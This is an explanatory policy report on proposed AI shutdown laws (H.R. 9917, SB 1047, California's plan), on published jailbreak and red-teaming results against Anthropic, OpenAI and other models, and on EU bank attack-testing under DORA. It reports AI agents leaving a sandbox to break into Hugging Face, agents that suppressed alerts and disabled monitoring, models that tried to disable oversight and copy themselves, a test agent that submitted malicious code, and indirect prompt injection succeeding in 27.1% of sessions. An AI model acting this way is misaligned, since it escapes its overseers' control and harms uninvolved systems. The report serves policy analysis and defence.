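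The comparison overstates a developer's incentive to refuse an order. An order might cover only one of its models, and the developer would save the cost of running a halted model. The Attorney General could ask a court to compel compliance, and a developer that defied the court would risk much more than the fine. But the Secretary can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, so it would not be due during the emergency. A penalty set as a share of revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, would put similar pressure on large and small developers.

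### How much training $100 million buys

The $100 million test looks simple, but converting it into computing operations requires a price and a speed. Assume that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips, a common type for training, at $2.50 an hour each. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. The calculation is then:

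$100 million ÷ $2.50 = 40 million chip-hours

40 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 operations

At $4 an hour, the same money buys about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, with lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the speed, it buys about 1.4 × 10^26. The threshold is therefore probably near 10^26, and more likely below that figure than above it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. SB 1047's test would have excluded those models. Whether H.R. 9917 would cover them depends on how far below 10^26 they were. At the first set of prices, a model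 trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $156 million and would be covered, while one trained with 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $52 million and would not.

Whether the law covers a model also depends on chip rental prices. If they halve, $100 million buys twice as many operations, and some models fall outside the law without becoming any safer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which worsen the problem because a developer may reach the same capability next year with less computing.

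The bill's wording may widen its scope. It counts the computing power used to "develop" a system, which could include experiments, failed runs and producing training data as well as the final training run. CISA may also consider a model's capabilities when it revises the definitions. It should probably do so from the start, because a model's cost is a poor guide to whether it can break into another company's servers.

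### Whether the incidents of 2026 would have counted

Congressman Ted Lieu said in his announcement that the bill addresses both the July break-in at Hugging Face and the June dispute in which the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, but the draft does not easily cover either event.

The bill's exclusion for tests makes it unclear whether the July break-in would be covered. OpenAI said that the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company in OpenAI's position could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The opposing argument is that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as work in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not require a controlled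 environment for "other structured testing", a phrase it does not define.

The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and developers would run fewer of these tests if they had to report each success to the government. Breaking into an uninvolved company serves no such testing purpose, so a court that considered the reason for the exclusion would probably count the break-in.

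A second obstacle is that the bill, as Broadband Breakfast reads it, covers only systems offered to third parties. That would leave out the research prototype at the centre of the July break-in. Roll Call reported that the agent combined the prototype with one of OpenAI's GPT models, which might be enough to bring the incident under the bill. Congress could resolve both obstacles by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment and by covering any model above the threshold that a company runs, whether or not it is on sale.

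The June case is harder to fit within H.R. 9917. Anthropic said the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round one model's safeguards. A person can jailbreak a model without the model pursuing a goal of its own, concealing anything or resisting a shutdown, and a research finding by itself causes no deaths or economic damage. So a Secretary with the bill's powers might still have had to use export law in June. That may be the right outcome, but it differs from what the sponsors promise.

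The bill would apply more naturally to the agents that OpenAI reported in October, which suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, if they ran on a model that OpenAI sells. Those agents were doing ordinary work, and the bill covers concealment from a monitoring system even when it causes no damage.

### California tries again

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) opens by referring to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and to agents that had worked alone or together to defeat companies' security measures. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, observed that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom did not yet require a shutoff in the order, but according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch"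 creation* (2026), he asked experts to consider one.

The state published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on the report, and the state agency that wrote it consulted California's Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds two details that H.R. 9917 lacks. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone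 wrong.

None of this is law. California legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". H.R. 9917 contains no clause overriding state shutdown laws, so a developer could eventually be subject to both federal and state shutdown requirements.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | H.R. 9917 (in committee) | California's plan (not yet a bill) |
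|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in revenue | Large AI systems; lawmakers still have to set the line |
| Capability | Halt training, models and derivatives the developer controls | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down | Contain and shut down models |
| Proof that it works | Yearly outside audit of compliance | None in the bill; CISA may add some | Demonstration by the developer |
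| Government order | None; a court could grant an injunction | Yes, after a covered incident | Yes, in an emergency |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |

The demonstration is the most useful idea in the table. Knight Capital's controls had passed an internal review on paper, but they did not help when its router malfunctioned. To demonstrate its switch, Tallis might let an inspector choose when to run the test, introduce a fault on a small share of its servers, and time how long the staff took to find and stop every affected version of the chatbot. Most customers would notice nothing. The test would also cover the human response, which accounted for most of the delay at both Knight and OpenAI.

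### Should developers have to have the ability?

The argument for a mandate is that AI systems can cause harm faster than courts can respond, that stopping a system limits the harm, and that developers can stop the systems they host but some will not be ready to do so in time unless a law requires it.

A judge can sometimes grant a temporary order on the day someone asks for it. But the person asking has to know whom to name, and Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had broken in. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so even a same-day order would have come too late. Speed is a good reason for the developer to have its own switch, but a much weaker reason to give one to the government, because the Secretary must first hear about an incident, make a finding and consult two other officials. With a 15-day reporting period, the Secretary might learn of the incident long after it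 was over.

Whether stopping a system limits the harm depends on where the switch is. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* begins with an imagined AI that attacks air traffic control and the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers to lock out the staff. A shutdown command sent through those servers would fail, so the developer would need another way to stop the system, such as separate controls over the network or the electricity supply. The scenario is a better argument for specifying how independent a switch must be than for having no switch.

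Shutting down a model can also cause harm. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need urgent attention, stopping it without warning could injure people who had nothing to do with the incident. H.R. 9917 addresses this risk only in part. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, but the Secretary's emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. That clause does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm the order itself would cause. SB 1047 placed that duty on the developer, and H.R. 9917 could place it on both the developer and the Secretary. Deployers need backups in any case, since a model can fail without anyone ordering it to stop.

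No wording can enable a developer to shut down copies of a model that others run from its published weights. SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controls, but H.R. 9917 lacks that limit and only requires CISA to consider how a company makes its weights available. A strict rule could therefore revive the 2024 objection by requiring a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights to shut down copies it cannot reach. Congress would do better to add SB 1047's limit and accept that the duty will not cover those copies.

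A mandate limited to hosted models would still cover the main products of the largest American developers, but it would cover less of the market if customers follow Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. That would have reached some open-weight copies on rented machines, but not copies on a user's own hardware. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement.

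The claim that developers will not be ready without a law is the most debatable step. Anthropic and OpenAI have both withdrawn models within about a day, though no law required them to have a switch. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in Lieu's announcement that brakes "are the reason cars go fast," meaning that developers who can control their agents will sell to more cautious customers. If Beall is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build good controls, and the law adds less than its supporters suggest.

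The July incident is evidence against this. OpenAI took ten days to contain it, and customers could not have rewarded better shutdown controls on a research model they never saw. A company also bears only part of the loss when its agents damage somebody else's systems, so it is likely to spend too little on stopping them.

Lieu's announcement also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is evidence of political support, but not that the capability would work. In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, an advocacy group, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to other servers. If models ever do this reliably outside the laboratory, developers will need to have built and tested their controls beforehand, because controls will be harder to add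 once a model is resisting.

A shutdown control is also an attractive target. A criminal who gained access to Tallis's switch could hold the hospital and several thousand other customers to ransom, and a hostile government could use it during a crisis. An attacker without access might still persuade an engineer to use the switch by forging an order from the Department of Homeland Security. H.R. 9917 does not require anyone to secure the switch or verify an order.

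Developers run this risk already, because whoever administers the servers can turn them off. A mandate would increase the risk if it forced companies to concentrate their controls in one place or give officials direct access, but the bill does neither. Tallis could let one engineer slow the chatbot or suspend an account, but require two people to halt the chatbot entirely. Requiring a second person would add some delay, but for a service that hospitals depend on, a few minutes is probably worth it to make the switch harder to misuse.

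On balance, it is justified to require that developers be able to shut down large hosted models. The cost should be modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue that already control their own servers, and a developer that never needs the switch loses little by preparing one. As drafted, though, the federal duty is too easy to satisfy on paper. It should require a demonstration like California's, a time limit, and a named person with authority to stop a system before investigating. It should also cover internal models.

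### Should officials be able to order its use?

The power to order a shutdown rests on a different claim, that a developer might recognise a danger and still refuse to stop. There is no clear example of this so far. In June Anthropic complied with an order whose legal basis was open to doubt. In July OpenAI's staff misjudged a warning, but OpenAI was already stopping the tests by the time the government could have learned about the break-in. A developer could plausibly refuse, though, because it believed its model was safe or because a shutdown would lose it $185 million in sales a day, and the people at risk would have no say in the decision.

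The strength of the case therefore depends on how narrow the power is. H.R. 9917's definition of loss of control supports Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about unclear grounds. It would cover a shopping agent that offers unauthorised discounts because customers respond well to them, since the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a model that obtains its own weights or disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, but these follow the word "including" and do not limit the definition. The proportionality requirement would make a total shutdown over discounts hard to defend, but it would not prevent the Secretary from issuing some kind of order.

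California's plan does not yet define "emergency" any more clearly. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, warns that without criteria, whoever has the authority will have to decide under pressure. A purely numerical trigger, such as ten deaths, would be too rigid because officials could not act until it was met. Lawmakers could instead require evidence that serious physical or economic harm is under way or imminent and that the developer has failed to contain it. The second condition, which comes from California's plan, would leave the decision with the developer while it was dealing with the problem.

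Vague grounds make political abuse easier. One of the four abilities in H.R. 9917 is to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or merely the developer's terms of service, and an emergency order may include that action. If the newspaper using Tallis were investigating the Secretary, the Secretary could respond to a minor incident by ordering Tallis to suspend the newspaper's account as a precaution. A court might well find the order disproportionate, but by then the newspaper could have lost its tools during an election. The public might not learn the reasons for the order, because the bill exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

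Supporters can reasonably reply that the government already has such a power and has used it with fewer rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. H.R. 9917 would at least require a finding, consultation, proportionality and a report to Congress. But it would leave the existing power in place. A Secretary who could not show that a covered incident had occurred could ask the Commerce Department to try export controls again. If the aim is to constrain the government's power, the bill should state that officials may halt a hosted model only under its terms.

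Its review process is also weak, because the official who issued the order decides on the petition against it and can reject the petition by doing nothing. US aviation law sets the same two deadlines but assigns the decision to a better reviewer. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends or revokes a certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim of an emergency, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must decide within five days. If the board finds no emergency, it suspends the order.

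A company under H.R. 9917 could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the draft does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. It could ask the court to suspend the order on the first day, but judges may hesitate to overrule a national security claim so quickly, particularly when the evidence is technical or secret.

Keeping an order in force during the appeal is reasonable, because a stay on request would let the developer keep a dangerous model running for a week by filing a petition. But an order that takes effect before independent review should not last indefinitely, and H.R. 9917 has no rule for ending one. The June export controls lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Secretary chose to lift them.

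Letting the government order a shutdown is therefore harder to justify than requiring developers to be able to carry one out, and Congress could pass only the requirement. If it wants both, a shutdown order should expire after about a week unless a court extends it. The government would then have time to deal with an emergency but would have to show a judge its evidence to keep the order in force.

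## What outside attackers found in AI systems

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 followed reports that outsiders had got past the models' safeguards. Since 2025, more than 2,000 people have tried to do the same to various models with the developers' permission. The published results of three test campaigns are detailed enough to show who attacked, how hard they tried and what they found.

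### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that filter what goes into and comes out of another model. One checks what the user sends, another checks the main model's answer as it is written, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trained them using a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

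Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first campaign, a bounty run through HackerOne, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and Anthropic told them how the filters were arranged. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total.

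The testers worked for more than 3,000 hours (the best estimate is 4,720) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic traced one apparent complete success to a fault in the surrounding software, which let an answer continue briefly after the filter had flagged it.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions already reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because building a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation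 assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it is less reassuring when an attacker already has some training and needs help with only two of the ten.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a second test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The four shared $55,000.

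The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A program graded each answer immediately, whereas a poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses as they appeared.

### Stronger filters and wrongly refused requests

The filters that survived the bounty were unusable in a product because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, most of it presumably harmless. Anthropic then trained a more lenient version that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and about 24% to the cost of running the model. The bounty's testers never attacked this version. In an automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 attack prompts succeeded against it, compared with 86% against a model without filters.

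In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later had people attack filters that were strict enough to be effective but lenient enough for practical use. They tested the 2025 design first, then three successive improvements.

| Filter | Effort by testers | Universal jailbreaks found | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average | 0.1% of a public set of chats |
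| One filter reading question and answer together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours | 0.1% of the same set |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 queries | None within the bounty | 0.1% of the same set, for the stronger filter alone |
| Final version | Over 1,700 hours | None | 0.05% of real traffic |

According to these figures, Anthropic strengthened the filters while reducing wrongful refusals. If Tallis handled ten million requests a day, the change from 0.38% to 0.05% would cut daily refusals from 38,000 to 5,000.

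The improvement in strength is less certain than the improvement in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also counted serious breaks, which were methods that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 in the 2025 design and two in its first replacement, or about half as many per query. The difference could be due to luck, because if the two filters had been equally weak, testers would still have found two or fewer of the 15 breaks in the replacement about a quarter of the time. The standard for a successful attack also changed. For the last two versions, an attack had to match the detail of an unguarded model, which may be harder than meeting the half-detail rule used for the first two.

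The bounty's testers found no universal jailbreak in the third filter, but experts working outside the bounty found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer that had relied on the bounty alone would have missed it.

Refusals can also affect some users much more than the average rate suggests. The 2025 filters refused chemistry questions more often than other questions. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block hacking work even when it was part of an authorised security test, because the model could not distinguish users who had permission from those who did not. A rate of 0.05% across all traffic could therefore include a much higher rate among chemists or security staff. Hugging Face met this kind of obstacle in July when it tried to use hosted models to investigate the break-in.

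### The 2025 competition against AI agents

Anthropic's testers were trying to extract information. In a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants attacked AI agents, which can also do damage through their actions. Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran the competition with sponsorship from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

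According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for shares of $171,800 by attacking AI agents. They made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and an attempt succeeded if the agent broke a specified rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges decided most cases, and AISI staff heard appeals.

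More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. Every model failed repeatedly, and testers produced every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed instructions directly, and in 27.1% when they placed instructions in material the agent would read while working, such as a web page or an e-mail. This matters for a deployer like the hospital in the Tallis example. Its booking agent reads letters and forms from strangers, so the attacker may not be the person using the chatbot.

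The percentages are only a rough guide to how the models compare. Some prizes were based on the number of successful breaks, so participants with a working method had a reason to repeat it. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants already had practice, which may have inflated its failure rate.

The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one try at each, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten tries. Attacks that worked on a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones too, so the same method could expose several developers at once.

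The paper found little sign that newer models resisted attacks much better than older ones, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant either. The organisers planned to keep the collection of 4,700 attacks private and add to it through later competitions. Developers could then use it to retest a repaired agent, but an agent trained to resist those attacks could score much better without becoming much harder to attack in new ways.

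### AISI's repeated tests

AISI staff have attacked the safeguards of a series of leading models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

The effort needed to break AI systems' safeguards has changed a great deal. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, testing each on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI attributes such gains to developers' work on defences. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

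However, biology was one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

Results from 2026 suggest that stronger protection now extends to hacking, though experts can still bypass it within a working day. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's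 safety report. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI then changed how it trained the next model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that repaired weaknesses have not returned.

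Those are a developer's measurements of its own product, and they do not show how many hours an AISI expert would now need. Outsiders may find it harder to supply that figure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models. AISI has still published work on recent OpenAI models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated hacking exercise, though that exercise tests the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards.

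### What a clean result proves

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

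If each hour of Anthropic's bounty counts as one attempt, 3,000 hours without a success give an upper bound of 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 500 people working 20 hours each would find about ten universal jailbreaks. The public challenge produced one in roughly 3,700 hours, well within the bound. For Anthropic's final 2026 filter, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak give a bound of about one per 570 hours. This bound is weaker than the 2025 prototype's because people spent less time attacking the new filter, which may well be better.

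Even this bound is probably too generous to the developer, because the hours were not independent. A tester who has spent 40 hours on one bad idea will probably waste the 41st as well. If each of the 183 active participants counts as a single attempt, the upper bound is 3/183, so as many as one in 61 similar people could succeed.

Attacks can also succeed more often when they adjust to a model's replies. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed. The strongest of those that adjusted to the replies succeeded against Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of the requests.

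The bound also does not cover attackers who differ from the testers. A government with a large budget has more to gain than a $15,000 prize, and later attackers can use methods that did not exist during the tests. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. One person who finds such a method can share it with thousands of people who could not have found it themselves.

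Attacking a system in real use is in some ways harder than attacking it in a test. Real attackers don't get the instant grading that Anthropic's challenge provided, and a developer that monitors its traffic can block them. Testing a filter that stays the same doesn't show how quickly the developer would block them.

Estimating the cost of a successful attack can be more informative than reporting that a model passed a test. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four models in July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure at $58 for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost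 more than $14,000. It said this result was "not a certificate of safety".

AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports the warning. Its experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, while FAR.AI's cheaper, automated search found none in the released model. These results don't conflict, because OpenAI had blocked the reported methods before FAR.AI's search, but AISI did not expect those methods to be the last. The same caution does not apply to the $58 result.

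Test results also depend on which jailbreaks count as failures. In June the US government restricted Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would not have treated that finding as a failure.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

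All of these testers attacked a model or its filters, but an intruder could instead attack the company that runs the model. Someone who stole Tallis's model weights could run the model without any filters, and someone who got into its administrators' accounts might be able to disable its monitoring or shutdown controls.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and staff messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the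 Washington Post's account.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The researchers saw contact details for some customers but did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The 12-hour figure does not include those days. The 27-hour average for the 2025 filters is incomplete in a similar way, because it excludes everyone who found nothing.

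Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, and the two companies disagree about whether it kept to the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of them, did not disclose everything it did and exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the minimum. Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

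Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. Stamos considered the problem real and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though many companies struggle with this. Thousands of hours of attacks on Claude's filters could not have revealed a weak connection in sales software. Finance regulators already require some banks to undergo tests of the whole organisation, while most published AI red-teaming tests only the model.

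### Legal protection for uninvited testers

A bounty gives permission to testers who follow its rules. Anyone else who attacks a system takes a legal risk, and so does an invited tester whom the company later accuses of exceeding that permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets victims sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but developers can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It is also unclear whether persuading a chatbot to give a forbidden answer counts as security research.

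The first argument for protecting outside testers is that a developer that controls access can exclude the people most likely to embarrass it, or withdraw an invitation after a bad result. A developer whose model can be broken for $58 has the most reason to block comparisons like FAR.AI's, though such comparisons are most needed for weak models. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may also keep quiet about a weakness that a criminal then finds independently.

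Automated filters can also mistake testers for attackers. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with accounts it considers high risk, and an honest red-teamer's account could easily be among them. The researcher would then be testing a stricter version than the public uses, and could overstate the public version's safety. Besides protecting researchers from lawsuits, developers would need to register them and let them test the ordinary version.

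The main objection is that testing can hurt people who never agreed to it. In 2026 AISI gave agents internet access during hacking tests to give them an attacker's usual tools, and one of them submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert, then reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had gone beyond their task in ten of them. It paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. It was able to resume most testing around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Amateur testers could lose control of a test just as this government institute did. Broad legal protection for testers would also give intruders an excuse, because anyone caught inside a network could claim to be doing research.

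The law could address much of this by treating the two kinds of testing differently. Someone who attacks a chatbot through an ordinary account mostly risks producing dangerous text. They should be protected from lawsuits and account closure if they report the weakness promptly and don't publish the method or the dangerous answers before the developer has had time to respond. Entering a company's internal systems exposes employees' and customers' data, so those testers should be protected only if they have permission, or at least stop as soon as they have proven the weakness and copy nothing unnecessary. Testing a supplier's software also requires the supplier's permission, which the developer cannot give through its own bounty program.

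Testers who want protection should also have to keep a complete record of everything they and their agents did. Part of the disagreement between Anthropic and Cathedral is about whether Cathedral disclosed all its activity, and a neutral reviewer with a full log could settle that.

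## Compulsory attack tests at European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires the largest banks in the EU to undergo simulated attacks and report the results to their supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose to let outsiders attack their models.

DORA's term for these tests is threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate the criminals or foreign governments most likely to target the bank, and they may attack its staff and suppliers as well as its computers. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical faults, often in one system at a time. The main rules are in Articles 26 and 27, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A firm must run a test at least every three years, unless its supervisor changes the interval, and the testers must attack the live systems that support its critical functions.

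### Which firms must test, and who may attack them

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard in force since July 2025, contains the detailed rules. It covers banks that regulators class as systemically important, along with clearing houses, securities depositories and the biggest payment companies, trading venues and insurers. A payment company, for example, qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. Supervisors can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test and add firms below the thresholds. Similar discretion would be useful in an AI law, because H.R. 9917's revenue test leaves out a new laboratory however dangerous its model is.

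Most firms may use their own staff as attackers if the supervisor agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test. At one test every three years, nine years could pass between tests by outsiders. But "significant" banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, must use outside testers every time.

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such attacks and at least two other testers with two years each. The testers must supply five references and carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. A firm that can't find qualified people may hire others in exceptional circumstances, provided it deals with the extra risk. An outside company must do the research on likely attackers, whoever carries out the attack.

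### One test from notice to attestation

The ECB can notify a large bank that it must run an attack test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how to run the test using TIBER-EU, a testing framework the ECB first published in 2018. The framework is a handbook, and only DORA and the technical standard are binding.

The bank sets up a small control team, which runs the test and hides it from almost everyone else. By 1 April the team must send the ECB a project plan and a code name for the test. By 1 July it must submit the scope, a document that lists all the bank's critical functions and gives a reason for each one left out of the test. The scope also sets targets for the attackers, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The bank's board approves the document before the ECB does. The ECB can also block the hiring of testers it considers unqualified.

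An intelligence company then spends about four weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for staff passwords, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack and proposes attack scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three, which together must cover a service outage, corrupted data and leaked information. Only one may be based on something other than the intelligence, such as a hypothetical future threat.

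The attack begins once the ECB has approved the intelligence report and the attack plan, and it lasts at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders don't know about it, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them what the standard calls a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test still reaches the inner defences. The attackers' report must record this help.

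Attacking live systems can crash them or destroy data, so the testers may not deliberately interrupt critical services or enter systems outside the scope. The ECB's guide suggests that contracts also forbid bribing or threatening employees. The control team can pause the test. The standard also requires "scope and date kill switches", presumably so that attack software stops working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed end date. Such a control might have helped AISI in 2026, when one of its test agents submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

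After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The attackers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the defenders must list the steps they detected, with computer records as proof, and both sides must replay the attack together. They then try ideas the attackers had no chance to test.

The ECB checks the two reports, and the bank has eight more weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the underlying cause, the proposed repair, when it should be finished, who is responsible and the risk of not fixing the weakness. If the bank uses all the time allowed and the attack lasts 12 weeks, the process takes about 60 weeks, plus the time the ECB needs to approve documents.

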